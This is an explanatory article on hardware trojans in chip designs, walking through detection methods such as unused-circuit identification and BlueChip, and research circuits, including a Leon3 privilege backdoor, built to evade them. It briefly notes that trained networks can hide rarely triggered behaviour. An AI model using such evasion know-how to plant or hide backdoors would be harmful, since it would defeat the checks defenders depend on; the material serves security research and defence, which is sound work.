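# Detecting dormant circuitry in hardware designs and trained networks

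## What is a dormant circuit, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit that someone hides in the design of a computer chip. Its trigger is the rare condition that activates it, such as one particular 64-bit number arriving on a set of wires. Its payload is what it does once activated, such as leaking a secret key, switching off a memory protection or stopping the chip altogether. Until the trigger occurs, the trojan is a dormant circuit and the chip works as its buyers expect. Between 2010 and 2014, researchers published unused-circuit identification (UCI), VeriTrust and FANCI, three methods of finding such circuits before the chip is manufactured. Trained neural networks can similarly contain a behaviour that almost no input brings out, though researchers began searching for these later.

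The hidden part can be tiny. In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, King, Tucek and colleagues (2008) altered Leon3, an open-source processor of about 1.79 million logic gates, and ran Linux on it. One alteration added 959 gates (0.05%). Any program could then gain read and write access to protected memory by putting an agreed sequence of bytes on the processor's data wires. Another alteration added 1,341 gates (0.08%) and 117 lines to about 11,200 lines of source code. It let an attacker send the machine a special network packet and then log in as administrator with a fixed password. Both altered processors ran at the test board's normal clock speed.

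### How a chip gets designed

Designers start from a specification of what the chip has to do and write the design as source code in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) compares much of this to ordinary programming, with millions of lines of code, libraries and components from several vendors, and a "compile" step at the end. That step, synthesis, turns the source code into a netlist, which describes the circuit as gates and the wires between them. Other tools then work out where each gate goes on the silicon, and a factory fabricates the chip.

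Before fabrication, engineers simulate the design on a set of inputs, called verification tests, and compare the outputs with the specification. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification takes 60–70% of the cost and schedule of developing a chip. The expense makes sense because nobody can patch a gate after the chip leaves the factory. Hicks and colleagues give the example of an arithmetic fault in Intel's Pentium processor, which led to a recall of five million chips at a cost of 500 million dollars.

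Even so, many flaws get past testing. In Siemens EDA's industry survey, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported that their first fabricated version worked, down from 14.4% in 2024. The figure is rough, since it comes from 320 participants. But most of these flaws are accidents that nobody was trying to hide.

### Gates, memory and a four-input example

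A wire in a digital circuit carries a value of 0 or 1. A gate takes the values on a few wires and produces a new value. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. In formulas, a product such as a·b stands for AND, and a plus sign stands for OR. A truth table lists the output for every combination of inputs, so a circuit with n inputs has a table with 2^n entries.

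Combinational logic consists of gates whose output depends only on their present inputs. Sequential logic also contains flip-flops, small storage elements that hold a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, so its output also depends on earlier inputs. According to *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026), a combinational trigger fires when certain signals coincide at one moment, while a sequential trigger fires after a series of events over several clock cycles, tracked by a counter or something similar.

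Zhang, Yuan and Xu (2014), in *DeTrust*, illustrate a trojan with a circuit small enough to check by hand:

f = d1·d2 + t1·t2·d2

We can read d2 as a request, for example a program's request for access to some part of memory, and d1 as permission. The intended part of the circuit is d1·d2, which grants a request (f = 1) when there is permission for it. The term t1·t2·d2 is the trojan. When t1 and t2 are both 1, the output equals d2, so the circuit grants every request, with or without permission.

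| t1, t2 | No request, no permission (d1=0, d2=0) | Request without permission (d1=0, d2=1) | Permission without request (d1=1, d2=0) | Permitted request (d1=1, d2=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |

Fifteen of the sixteen entries match those of a circuit without the trojan. The exception is the entry for a request without permission in the bottom row. The trigger alone does not expose the trojan, because the output is still correct when t1 = t2 = 1 and the request is permitted. Tests that never set t1 and t2 to 1 at the same time will find no errors.

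### Who could put it there

Few companies design every part of a chip themselves. They buy ready-made blocks, such as USB controllers, and connect them to their own work. A block may do everything its data sheet promises and also something the data sheet leaves out. In *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources*, Waksman (2014) puts the number of bought-in blocks in a modern design at tens to hundreds, many of them from small groups of designers, and regards their vendors as the most obvious and immediate threat. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (Rahman, Saha and colleagues, 2026) still lists third-party blocks among the things that complicate security checks on today's chips. An employee who holds a grudge or secretly works for someone else could also add hidden circuitry.

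The papers on UCI and VeriTrust share a threat model (a set of assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do), which *DeTrust* adopts. A rogue designer or supplier can alter the source code or the netlist but does not control the verification tests, which a separate group of engineers usually runs. In *DeTrust*, Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker may know everything about these tests. The defender can examine the source code or the netlist. Recent work makes similar assumptions. In *ADVERSARIAL* (2026), a paper on detection, the attacker is a malicious block vendor or outsourced design house, and the defender receives the netlist. Trojans that a factory adds during fabrication are a separate problem because they do not appear in the netlist.

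Defenders also assume that engineers will notice if a test activates the trojan, as *VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) states explicitly. This lets a defender treat whatever behaviour the tests have exercised as clean and concentrate on the rest. The assumption is generous, since a payload that quietly copies data might not disturb any output that an engineer compares. Waksman's threat model, by contrast, allows for some of the testers, though not all, to be complicit.

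### The odds of hitting a trigger

Suppose the trigger is one particular value on n wires. There are 2^n possible values, so a single random test hits it with chance 1 in 2^n, and N random tests hit it with a chance of about N/2^n as long as that number stays small. In the toy circuit n is 2, and a tester would stumble on the trigger after four tries on average. With 64 wires the picture changes completely. 2^64 is about 1.8 × 10^19, so a billion random tests hit the trigger with a chance of

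10^9 / (1.8 × 10^19) ≈ 5 in 10^11,

or roughly one in 18 billion. To get an even chance, a tester would need about 1.3 × 10^19 tests, which at a billion tests a second comes to some four hundred years.

Simulation is far slower than that. Waksman notes that random verification runs typically last no longer than millions of clock cycles, and usually assumes that the chance of a trigger firing by accident is 2^-64 or smaller. Hicks and colleagues mention a trigger that waits for a specific 128-bit value. A billion random tests would have about a 3 in 10^30 chance of hitting that value.

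A sequential trigger may not need an unusual input. Waksman's example is a 40-bit counter that goes up by one at every clock tick. In a finished chip running at a billion ticks a second, it reaches its limit about 18 minutes after power-on. A simulation of ten million cycles covers about one hundred-thousandth of that count. Emulators, which run the design on special hardware before fabrication, are faster. Rahman and colleagues put emulator speeds on large designs in the range of millions of cycles a second. At one million a second, the counter would still take almost thirteen days to reach its limit, and its designer could lengthen that time by adding a few bits.

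In practice, engineers supplement random tests with tests for the cases that the specification describes, steer the random ones towards awkward situations, and use coverage measures to find parts of the design they have not yet exercised. This works reasonably well for accidental faults, because a fault usually spoils something the chip was supposed to do. A trojan instead adds a function, and Zhang and colleagues point out in *VeriTrust* that verification is designed to show that the chip performs its specified functions, not to find added ones. The attacker can also choose the trigger after studying the tests. King and colleagues thought that a trojan waiting for a specific input would "almost certainly pass testing". However, the attacker must then find a way to get that input to the finished chip.

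### Why not prove the design correct?

Testing samples a design's behaviour, while formal verification tries to prove mathematically that the design has some property for every possible input and state. If engineers could verify a whole chip against a complete description of what it should do, they would expose any trojan of the kind in the table. Two obstacles usually prevent this.

One difficulty is that a proof needs a specification to compare the design with, and the buyer of a block often has no trusted model to use, as Zhang and colleagues observe in both papers. The specification must also say what the design must not do. The toy circuit, even with its trojan, obeys the rule "every permitted request gets granted" in all sixteen entries of its truth table. Catching the trojan takes the further rule "no other request gets granted", and for a real chip someone has to think of every such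 rule and write it down. Rahman and colleagues count the difficulty of specifying complete security intent among the main obstacles to using formal methods on large chips.

The other difficulty is size. King and colleagues give the example of a modest processor with sixteen 32-bit registers, a 16-kilobyte store for recent instructions and a 64-kilobyte store for recent data. Together these hold 655,872 bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so the processor has at least 2^655,872 states, a number with almost 200,000 digits. Proof tools do not check states one at a time, so this number overstates the difficulty, but they do run out of time and memory on large designs. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes commercial chips as having hundreds of thousands to millions of nets, the wires that connect gates. In practice,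 engineers prove selected properties of selected parts, such as the access rules of one subsystem.

It has become harder to say how long size will remain an obstacle to formal verification. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*, proved that a multi-core processor design follows its instruction set, the contract between a processor and its software, even though its cores execute instructions out of order to save time. The theorem holds for any program and any number of cores, and AI agents wrote most of the proof. It leaves out the caches (the fast local memories) and some standard ways of speeding up a core, so it does not yet cover a commercial chip. Writing proofs is taking less human labour, but a proof still needs a specification. Lee and Kang designed theirs themselves, and the agents needed their approval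 to change it. A company that buys a circuit block from an unfamiliar supplier may have no comparable specification to start from.

### Searching for the inactivity itself

A trojan passes the tests because it stays inactive while they run. But someone with the netlist can search for circuitry that stays inactive, without knowing the trigger or the payload.

The toy circuit shows three signs of dormancy. First, as long as the tests never set t1 and t2 to 1 together, f always equals d1·d2, so a wire carrying d1·d2 could replace the gate that adds the trojan's term. UCI looks for logic that could be replaced this way. Second, the output never depends on t1 or t2 during those tests, and VeriTrust looks for inputs that have no effect during testing. Third, flipping t1 changes the output in only one of the eight settings of the other three inputs. FANCI looks for inputs with so little influence,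 which can be measured from the truth table without running tests. Legitimate logic, such as error handling, can also be inactive, so some of the logic these methods flag will be harmless.

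## How does unused-circuit identification find logic that the tests never needed?

Verification teams can already find inactive logic in a rough way with code coverage, the percentage of source lines that the tests execute. A defender could treat the lines that never ran as suspicious. Simulators also offer stricter measures, such as branch coverage, which records whether the tests took both sides of every choice in the code, and toggle coverage, which records whether every wire switched from 0 to 1 and back.

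Hicks and colleagues proposed UCI in 2010 after finding that an attacker can get full coverage without ever exposing the trojan.

### Full coverage with the attack still hidden

Their counterexample consists of three multiplexers. A multiplexer is a switch with two data inputs and a control wire, whose value decides which input passes through to the output. In the example, a wire called Good carries the value the circuit should produce and a wire called Attack carries the value the attacker wants. Two control wires, Ctl0 and Ctl1, set the switches:

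- X takes the value of Good if Ctl0 is 0, and of Attack if Ctl0 is 1.
- Y takes the value of Good if Ctl1 is 0, and of Attack if Ctl1 is 1.
- Out takes the value of X if Ctl0 is 0, and of Y if Ctl0 is 1.

| Ctl0, Ctl1 | X | Y | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Good | Good | Good |
| 0, 1 | Good | Attack | Good |
| 1, 0 | Attack | Good | Good |
| 1, 1 | Attack | Attack | **Attack** |

Suppose the tests include the first three settings but not the fourth. They execute all three lines and take both sides of each choice, so line coverage and branch coverage are both 100%. Out carries the right value in every test. Hicks and colleagues hid some of their own experimental trojans this way, and coverage metrics did not reveal them.

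Coverage records only whether a line ran, and a line can run without affecting anything. At the setting 1, 0, wire X carries the attack value, but the last multiplexer passes Y, so nothing downstream receives the attack value.

### Comparing the two ends of a path

UCI instead checks whether a stretch of logic ever changed the value passing through it. It first reads the source code and builds a data-flow graph, a map of which signals feed which. From this map it lists every pair (s, t) in which data can travel from a source signal s to a sink signal t, directly or through other logic. It then simulates the design on the ordinary verification tests, compares the two values in each pair at every clock cycle, and discards a pair as soon as they differ. It lists the pairs that remain after the last test as suspects.

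If a pair survives, its two ends matched throughout the tests, so a plain wire from s to t could have replaced the logic between them without changing any test's outcome. If the ends differed even once, the logic affected the signal during a test whose outcome the engineers compared with the specification. UCI therefore needs no new tests.

A value that passes through a flip-flop arrives one clock tick late, so each entry that Hicks and colleagues describe in a 2010 talk records a source, a sink and the delay between them. The program works backwards from the outputs and adds one to the delay whenever it crosses a flip-flop. During simulation, it compares the sink with the value the source had that many ticks earlier.

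The multiplexer circuit has no flip-flops, so every delay is zero. It yields eight pairs: Good and Attack each feed X, Y and Out, and X and Y each feed Out. If we assume for simplicity that Good and Attack never carry the same value, the three tests that gave full coverage have this effect:

| Ctl0, Ctl1 | What the wires carry | Pairs discarded | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | X, Y and Out carry Good | (Attack, X), (Attack, Y), (Attack, Out) | 5 |
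| 0, 1 | Y carries Attack; X and Out carry Good | (Good, Y), (Y, Out) | 3 |
| 1, 0 | X carries Attack; Y and Out carry Good | (Good, X), (X, Out) | 1 |

Only the pair (Good, Out) remains. Connecting Good directly to Out would change no test result and would cut off the attack value completely. A fourth test with the setting 1, 1 would also eliminate this pair, but Out would then carry the attack value during the test, where the engineers could see it.

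### The rule applied to the example circuit

The same procedure works on the earlier circuit f = d1·d2 + t1·t2·d2, in which t1 and t2 form the trigger. Wire h2 carries the intended part, d1·d2, and wire h1 carries the trojan's term, t1·t2·d2. Data flows between eleven pairs of signals, and three tests are enough to discard ten of them.

| d1, d2, t1, t2 | h2 | h1 | f | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
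| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (d2, h1), (t1, f), (t2, f), (h1, f) |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (d1, h2), (d1, f), (t1, h1) |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (d2, h2), (d2, f), (t2, h1) |

That leaves (h2, f), and the logic between them is the OR gate that adds the trojan's term. The two wires differ only when the trojan grants a request (d2 = 1) without permission (d1 = 0), so any test that rules out this pair also exposes the trojan.

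In *VeriTrust*, Zhang and colleagues state a general condition under which UCI is guaranteed to flag a trojan. If the payload is separate from the circuit's normal function, some wire carries the normal result on its own. That wire equals the final output whenever the trojan is inactive, so UCI flags the pair. An attacker can wire the trojan to avoid this, and Sturton, Hicks and colleagues built trojans with no such pair in *Defeating UCI* (2011).

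For trojans that meet the condition, poor tests make the list longer but don't hide the trojan. For example, if no test sets t1 to 1, the pair (t1, h1) stays on the list along with (h2, f). With no tests, UCI would flag every pair in the design. The practical difficulty is that harmless logic fills the list, and someone has to decide what to do about it.

### BlueChip: remove first, repair later

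Hicks and colleagues built BlueChip, a system that automatically removes all the flagged logic and has software make up for any mistakes while the chip is running. They wanted to avoid having an engineer inspect each flagged pair, because someone looking at unfamiliar logic may not be able to tell a trojan from a rarely needed feature.

For each surviving pair, BlueChip rewrites the design's code to connect the source directly to the sink. The rest of the chip then receives the source's value, which matched the sink's in every test. BlueChip still computes the original logic's value but sends it only to a comparator. If the two values ever differ, which never happened in testing, the comparator raises an exception. The processor then interrupts the current program and runs a handler routine in the operating system.

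In one of their examples, a trojan targets the bit that puts a processor into supervisor mode, in which the operating system runs with full privileges. The trojan places a multiplexer in the bit's path, and a hidden signal switches the multiplexer's output to a constant 1. Since no test turns on the hidden signal, the bit has the same value before and after the multiplexer, and UCI flags the pair. BlueChip then connects the two points directly, bypassing the multiplexer. When an attacker later activates the trojan from an ordinary program, the old logic produces a 1 while the bypass still carries a 0, and the mismatch triggers the handler.

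The handler cannot distinguish a trojan from a useful circuit that the tests missed, so it treats both the same way. It reads the interrupted instruction, works out the correct result from the processor's published instruction set, writes that result to the registers and memory, and lets the program continue. If the missing circuit was a trojan, the program gets only what the instruction set specifies, which does not include supervisor privileges. If the circuit was legitimate, the program still gets its correct result, only a little later than usual, so UCI can flag a good deal of harmless logic.

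Software has replaced missing hardware before. Hicks and colleagues compare BlueChip to processors sold without a floating-point unit, the circuitry for arithmetic on fractional numbers, where the operating system does the same arithmetic with integer instructions. The designers of those processors know which instructions software must emulate. But a circuit that BlueChip removes may not belong to any particular instruction, so exceptions can occur at unpredictable times.

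The handler also has to run on the same processor, with the same parts missing, and in the first version this caused an endless loop. One trojan waited for a program to store a particular value in memory. BlueChip removed the trojan and raised an exception when the value appeared. The handler then tried to emulate the store by issuing an identical one, which raised the exception again. The researchers rewrote the handler to reach the same result with different instructions. To compute a OR b, for example, it inverts both values and applies NAND (an AND with its output inverted). It can also store a word one byte at a time. The emulator took about a week to write and has 1,759 lines of code, partly because the processor's instruction set is simple.

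BlueChip needs hardware that supports exceptions, can cancel half-finished work, and gives software access to the chip's internal state. Processors generally meet all three requirements. A third-party USB controller probably has no instruction set for software to fall back on, so engineers would have to inspect its flagged pairs themselves.

### Three trojans in the Leon3

Hicks and colleagues tested the whole system on Leon3, the open-source processor that King and colleagues had attacked two years earlier. They ran it with Linux at 100 MHz on an FPGA, a chip whose circuitry users can reconfigure, and applied UCI to the processor's core pipeline, the part that executes instructions. Each of three versions of the processor contained one trojan:

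- The privilege escalation trojan watches for a particular sequence of instructions and then switches the processor into supervisor mode.
- The memory redirection trojan watches for a sequence of bytes in the data that programs store. It treats the bytes that follow as an address, and sends the next read or write of that block of memory to the new address, regardless of memory protection.
- The shadow mode trojan waits for a particular stored value and then hands control to hidden code inside the processor. The researchers built the trigger and the handover but left out the hidden code.

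The researchers used the test suite that ships with Leon3 and the official suite that checks compatibility with SPARC, the instruction set that Leon3 implements. They then wrote five tests to cover gaps in those suites, such as instructions that SPARC treats as optional. The table gives the number of suspicious pairs at each stage, with the number that belonged to the trojan in brackets.

| Trojan | Before testing | After Leon3 suite | After adding SPARC suite | After adding five custom tests |
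|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 3,046 (2) | 103 (1) | 87 (1) | 39 (1) |
| Memory redirection | 3,098 (54) | 110 (8) | 94 (8) | 46 (8) |
| Shadow mode | 3,051 (8) | 103 (1) | 87 (1) | 39 (1) |

In every version, at least one of the trojan's pairs remained flagged after all the tests. So did 38 harmless pairs, as expected if the same untested parts of the processor turn up each time. For the privilege trojan, UCI cleared almost 99% of the original pairs, but 38 of the 39 it flagged were false positives. This list would be a poor alarm for engineers, though it is short enough to inspect. The false positives matter much less when UCI is used with BlueChip.

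Five of the custom tests removed 48 of the remaining 87 pairs in the privilege version, while the entire SPARC suite had removed 16. Tests aimed at neglected functions therefore seem far more useful to UCI than further tests of familiar ones. *COVERT* (2026) uses language models to write programs that cause rare events inside a processor, and reports more than 80% trigger coverage for the rarest 5% of events on two open-source processors. Those programs are meant to set off trojans directly, but they could also serve as tests that shorten UCI's list.

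### What happened when the attacks ran

The researchers wrote software to trigger each trojan on the modified processors. BlueChip prevented all three attacks. After the privilege and shadow mode attacks, the system recovered and went on running other programs.

The processor did not recover from the memory redirection attack. When an exception occurs, Leon3 clears the unfinished work in its pipeline, but this trojan did not respond to the reset signal and kept its internal state. The resulting mismatch remained when the handler finished, so the processor called the handler repeatedly without making progress. The attacker gained no access to protected memory, though anyone who knew the trigger could presumably still hang the machine. Hicks and colleagues thought a more thorough reset would solve the problem.

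To measure the slowdown, the researchers timed three ordinary jobs 100 times each: fetching a web page, compiling a program and decompressing an image. All three ran correctly even though BlueChip had removed some harmless logic. The software handler added 0.3% to the running time on average, mostly because of just two of the flagged pairs. The added hardware increased running time by about 1.4%, largely because the comparators in the memory redirection version forced a 5% lower clock speed. The clock speed did not change in the other two versions. BlueChip added less than 1% to the circuit area on average, and less than 0.5% to power consumption.

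Exceptions were rare enough for a slow handler to be acceptable. In a December 2010 article, Hicks and colleagues put the worst case at one every 200 milliseconds. Their conference paper gives 20 milliseconds, but its chart fits the later figure. Compiling caused by far the most exceptions, apparently because it switches often between ordinary programs and the operating system. Many of the surviving pairs were in the circuitry that handles these switches, which suggests that the three suites had tested it least.

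These results show that the idea works on a real processor running a real operating system. They are weaker evidence of how many kinds of trojan UCI can catch, because the detector's designers also built the three trojans. In *VeriTrust*, Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test on 33 trojans, most from a public collection called Trust-Hub. They moved the source-code trojans into a different open-source design and ran the 17 tests that came with it.

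UCI found all 12 of the source-code trojans built in the usual style. It also found the five gate-level trojans that the researchers had not rebuilt to evade it, but it missed most of the 16 that were built to evade it. Plain line, branch, toggle and path coverage each caught 11 of the 12 source-code trojans, probably because whoever wrote them had made no effort to get their lines executed. All four missed the same one, a block of purely combinational logic in which every wire had switched both ways during testing. UCI caught it because its output had always equalled the normal result. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) still lists UCI among the techniques for checking a design before fabrication.

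### Limits that the inventors named

Hicks and colleagues pointed out three ways a trojan might get past their method. One arises because the implementation omits the control signals of multiplexers to keep the analysis simple, which is why the list of eight pairs for the multiplexer circuit leaves out Ctl0 and Ctl1. A trojan that changed the processor's state purely through control signals would not appear in any pair. The researchers expected that including these signals would probably fix this but make the list longer.

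Corrupted tests are a more basic danger. An attacker could add a test that activates the trojan and records the wrong result as the expected one. The values at the two ends of the path would then differ, UCI would discard the pair, and the engineers would see the test pass. The threat model rules this out by assuming that the attacker does not control the tests. Hicks and colleagues also checked the expected results in their test suites independently, using BlueChip's emulator, which already computes what each instruction should do.

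Unchecked outputs are harder to deal with because no one needs to tamper with anything. UCI clears a pair assuming that someone checked the outcome against the specification, but the specification sometimes leaves the outcome undefined. The SPARC specification, for example, gives designers some freedom over the order in which several processors see each other's changes to memory. A trojan could act within that freedom during the tests and make the values in its pairs differ, so UCI would clear it. Hicks and colleagues correctly reply that such a trojan has to be active during testing, so a test that examined this behaviour could catch it directly, although someone would have to think of that test.

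Later work suggests that this gap is wide. Fern, San and Cheng (2017) argue in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems* that existing methods cannot detect trojans that affect only behaviour the specification leaves open. Fern and Cheng (2019) give a small example in *Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots*: a queue that stores up to 16 bytes and returns them in order. Two control wires must both be 1 for a read, and the tests compare the output with the expected byte only during reads. The trojan copies incoming data straight to the output when only one of the two wires is 1. If the tests happen to include that setting, UCI may not flag the trojan, because its logic has changed a value during testing without causing a check to fail.

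Fern and Cheng look for missing checks instead. Their program goes through the simulation records and lists the conditions under which no check applies to a given signal. A solver (a program that searches for inputs satisfying a logical formula) then determines whether the signal could carry anything new under those conditions. In the queue without the trojan, the output was unchecked under four conditions. Under three, it could only stay constant or keep its old value, so the engineers could safely ignore them. The solver marked the fourth, a read from an empty queue, as dangerous, and the analysis showed that the design was missing a function. The method also detected the trojan when Fern and Cheng added it.

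## How did hidden circuits escape unused-circuit identification?

UCI flags a trojan when two connected wires carry the same value in every test. In 2011, a year after UCI was published, Sturton and colleagues kept its threat model and built trojans that contain no such pair of wires. Two of the four researchers, Matthew Hicks and Samuel King, had helped invent UCI.

### Three conditions for an invisible trojan

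The researchers wanted a program to search for these circuits, so they needed a definition of a hidden circuit that a program could check. This is awkward because a single AND gate, for example, is neither malicious nor harmless until someone says what the designer wanted. They therefore considered only small combinational circuits with two separate kinds of input. The normal function uses the ordinary inputs, while the trigger inputs serve only to set off the hidden behaviour. A circuit counted as a successful attack on UCI if it met three conditions:

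- It has hidden behaviour: switching the trigger inputs to one particular setting can change the output.
- It passes the tests: at every other setting, the trigger inputs have no effect on the output.
- It has no pair for UCI to flag: whenever data can flow from one wire to another, some input that leaves the trigger off makes the two wires differ.

The program can recognise hidden behaviour without a specification because the trigger inputs are separate from the normal inputs. If the trigger inputs also took part in the normal function, changing them would alter the output of harmless circuits too. Sturton and colleagues did not expect real trojans to keep the two separate, and thought an attack in which every input takes part in the normal function was particularly plausible. Their conditions describe some of the circuits that escape UCI, and there may be many others.

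### A circuit with no pair to flag

The smallest circuit they found consists of two multiplexers. Until someone triggers it, it behaves like an AND gate, as the earlier example circuit does, so we can use the same names: d1 and d2 for the ordinary inputs, t1 and t2 for the trigger inputs. It has one internal wire, h, and an output, f. The published truth table has these sixteen entries:

| t1, t2 | d1=0, d2=0 | d1=0, d2=1 | d1=1, d2=0 | d1=1, d2=1 |
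|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | h=0, f=0 | h=0, f=0 | h=1, f=0 | h=1, f=1 |
| 0, 1 | h=0, f=0 | h=0, f=0 | h=0, f=0 | h=0, f=1 |
| 1, 0 | h=0, f=0 | h=0, f=0 | h=1, f=0 | h=1, f=1 |
| 1, 1 | h=1, **f=1** | h=1, **f=1** | h=1, f=0 | h=1, f=1 |

In the top three rows, f is always 0, 0, 0, 1, as it would be for an AND gate, so the trigger inputs make no difference. In the bottom row, two entries are wrong. If d1 again stands for permission, the circuit now outputs 1 without it.

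The internal wire behaves differently. With d1 at 1 and t1 at 0, changing t2 from 0 to 1 changes h from 1 to 0, but f stays the same. The trigger inputs therefore have visible effects inside the circuit during ordinary tests, and these effects never reach the output. UCI checks only whether two wires ever differ, and four tests are enough to separate all nine pairs that the paper compares:

| d1, d2, t1, t2 | h | f | Pairs discarded | Pairs left |
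|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | (d2, h), (t1, h), (t2, h), (d1, f), (h, f) | 4 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | (t1, f) | 3 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | (d1, h), (t2, f) | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | (d2, f) | 0 |

The output is correct in all four tests, so the engineers see nothing wrong and UCI has nothing left to report. The earlier example circuit had a separate wire, h2, for the normal result d1·d2, but in this circuit that result first appears at the output.

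### How many such circuits there are

A program found this circuit by enumerating circuits with one or two ordinary inputs, two trigger inputs and up to three gates, and keeping those that met the conditions. The researchers ran a separate search for every combination of five gate types (AND, OR, NOT, NAND and multiplexer) and limited each search to ten minutes.

Sturton and colleagues found 2,317 distinct circuits, which compute 75 distinct output functions. Two ordinary inputs have four settings, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible functions when the circuit is dormant and 16 when it is triggered. This gives 256 combinations, the figure they use for comparison, though strictly it should be 240, because in 16 of them the trigger changes nothing. A brief search covered about 30% of the possible functions, and a longer one could only increase that share. Circuits of three gates or fewer could produce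 27 of the 75 functions. The other 48 came from circuits of four to seven gates, which the program had built during the search.

The number of functions matters more than the number of circuits, because an attacker needs a trojan that imitates the particular logic it replaces. The researchers could not say definitively how far UCI restricts an attacker's choice, but they thought 75 functions gave a reasonable chance of finding a suitable one.

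### A working backdoor in the Leon3

Hicks and colleagues had caught a trojan that switched the Leon3 processor into supervisor mode. Sturton and colleagues added a backdoor with the same effect to the same processor in the same configuration. A program triggers the backdoor by executing a particular instruction twice in a row. The change added 19 lines of code and removed 7. The altered processor passed the official SPARC certification tests and ran Linux on an FPGA, where an ordinary program used the backdoor to enter supervisor mode.

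UCI initially detected a trace of the backdoor. The researchers ran UCI with the test suite that comes with the Leon3, which happened not to contain their chosen instruction. Two signals that record whether the current and previous instructions match it therefore stayed at 0 throughout, and UCI flagged them. After the researchers added a single use of the instruction to the suite, UCI found no sign of the backdoor.

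This broke their own rule that the attacker does not control the tests. They call the choice of instruction a mistake and argue that an attacker who knew the test suite would have picked an instruction that already occurred in it, but never twice in a row. The argument is convincing, but they did not repeat the experiment with a better instruction.

They also checked whether UCI might catch the backdoor by luck. If the backdoor lay between the two ends of a harmless flagged pair, an engineer reviewing that pair might come across it. None of the flagged pairs enclosed any of the backdoor's gates.

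BlueChip, the system that removes flagged logic and emulates it in software, did not stop the attack either, because UCI had not flagged the backdoor. The attack could still have failed if BlueChip had removed a harmless circuit that the trigger instructions need, because software would then have carried out those instructions and the backdoor might never have received them. To check for this, the researchers compared UCI's lists of flagged circuits with and without a test that runs the trigger instructions. The lists were identical, so these instructions still ran in hardware.

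### Why extra tests make UCI miss more

In the Leon3 experiment, adding one test made UCI miss a trojan it had previously detected. Sturton and colleagues found that this can happen with any stealthy trojan. Tests can only remove pairs from UCI's list. In the four-test table above, engineers who stopped after three tests would still have (d2, f) on their list and might find the trojan by investigating it. The fourth test is sensible and gives a correct result, but it removes this last pair. By contrast, every trojan in the original UCI experiments still had a flagged pair after all the tests.

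Extra tests also give the engineers more chances to set off the trojan and see a wrong output. In the two-multiplexer circuit, two of the sixteen entries are wrong, so a random input exposes the trojan one time in eight. An attacker would want a much rarer trigger, and Sturton and colleagues showed that some of their circuits extend to a trigger of any width. With 64 trigger wires, a billion extra random tests would barely raise the chance of hitting the trigger, but they may clear many of the pairs that would have led the engineers to the trojan.

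The researchers concluded from this that an attacker can be reasonably confident of escaping both UCI and ordinary testing, however much testing is done. This goes a little too far, because after very few tests the trojan's pairs would still be on the list, as they were on the Leon3. But as Zhang and colleagues point out in *DeTrust*, a small number of tests also leaves so many false positives on the list that nobody could examine them all.

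The conclusion also assumes random tests. Tests aimed at rare events, such as those in *COVERT*, are more likely to trigger a trojan, but they can also rule out signal pairs that UCI would otherwise flag. FANCI avoids the problem because it doesn't use tests.

### Three repairs that failed

UCI's inventors had already suggested extending the analysis to include the control wires of multiplexers. This extension would not have caught the Leon3 backdoor, which contains no multiplexers. All 2,317 circuits also escape the extended version, because the search program had treated every input of every gate, including control wires, as a possible source of data.

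Hidden circuits can escape UCI even if the design is first translated into simple gates. This translation exposes the wires inside components such as multiplexers, which might reveal the trojan. But Sturton and colleagues found circuits made only of NAND gates that escape UCI, and others for each of the ten possible pairs of gate types. The Leon3 backdoor uses only AND, OR and NOT gates.

A more promising idea was to look for logic that a single gate could replace, as well as logic that a wire could replace. This would expose the two-multiplexer circuit, which acts as an AND gate until someone triggers it. The researchers responded with another multiplexer circuit, in which a single multiplexer could not replace any part. The evidence here is more limited, since they give one counterexample and consider only one type of replacement gate. Still, a defender who allowed more types would presumably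 also flag more harmless logic.

### Saying which trojans a detector covers

Sturton and colleagues trace these failures to the use of tests as the only description of correct behaviour. Tests specify what the circuit should do only on the inputs they contain, which leaves out nearly all of a processor's possible inputs. Malicious behaviour could be defined as any behaviour outside a complete specification, but without one it is unclear what a detector should look for. The researchers regard the general problem as equivalent to proving the circuit correct.

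The researchers therefore ask anyone who proposes a detector to name the class of hidden circuits it covers and justify why that class includes every attack we might care about. UCI's class was only implicit, and consisted of malicious circuits that stay inactive throughout testing. The new trojans fell outside it because parts of them were active during the tests without affecting the result. The researchers also say that future detectors should not rely on trigger inputs being separate from ordinary ones, since they had imposed this separation only to make their search easier.

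In *VeriTrust*, Zhang and colleagues similarly object that "unused circuit" has no rigorous definition and that UCI's success depends on how the attacker builds the trojan. They say their own method covers trojans that add a function and leave the normal ones intact. Haider, Jin and colleagues (2014) go further in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection*. They define a class of trojans that grows exponentially with the number of wires in the design, and prove that their detector, HaTCh, has only a negligible probability of missing a trojan in this class.

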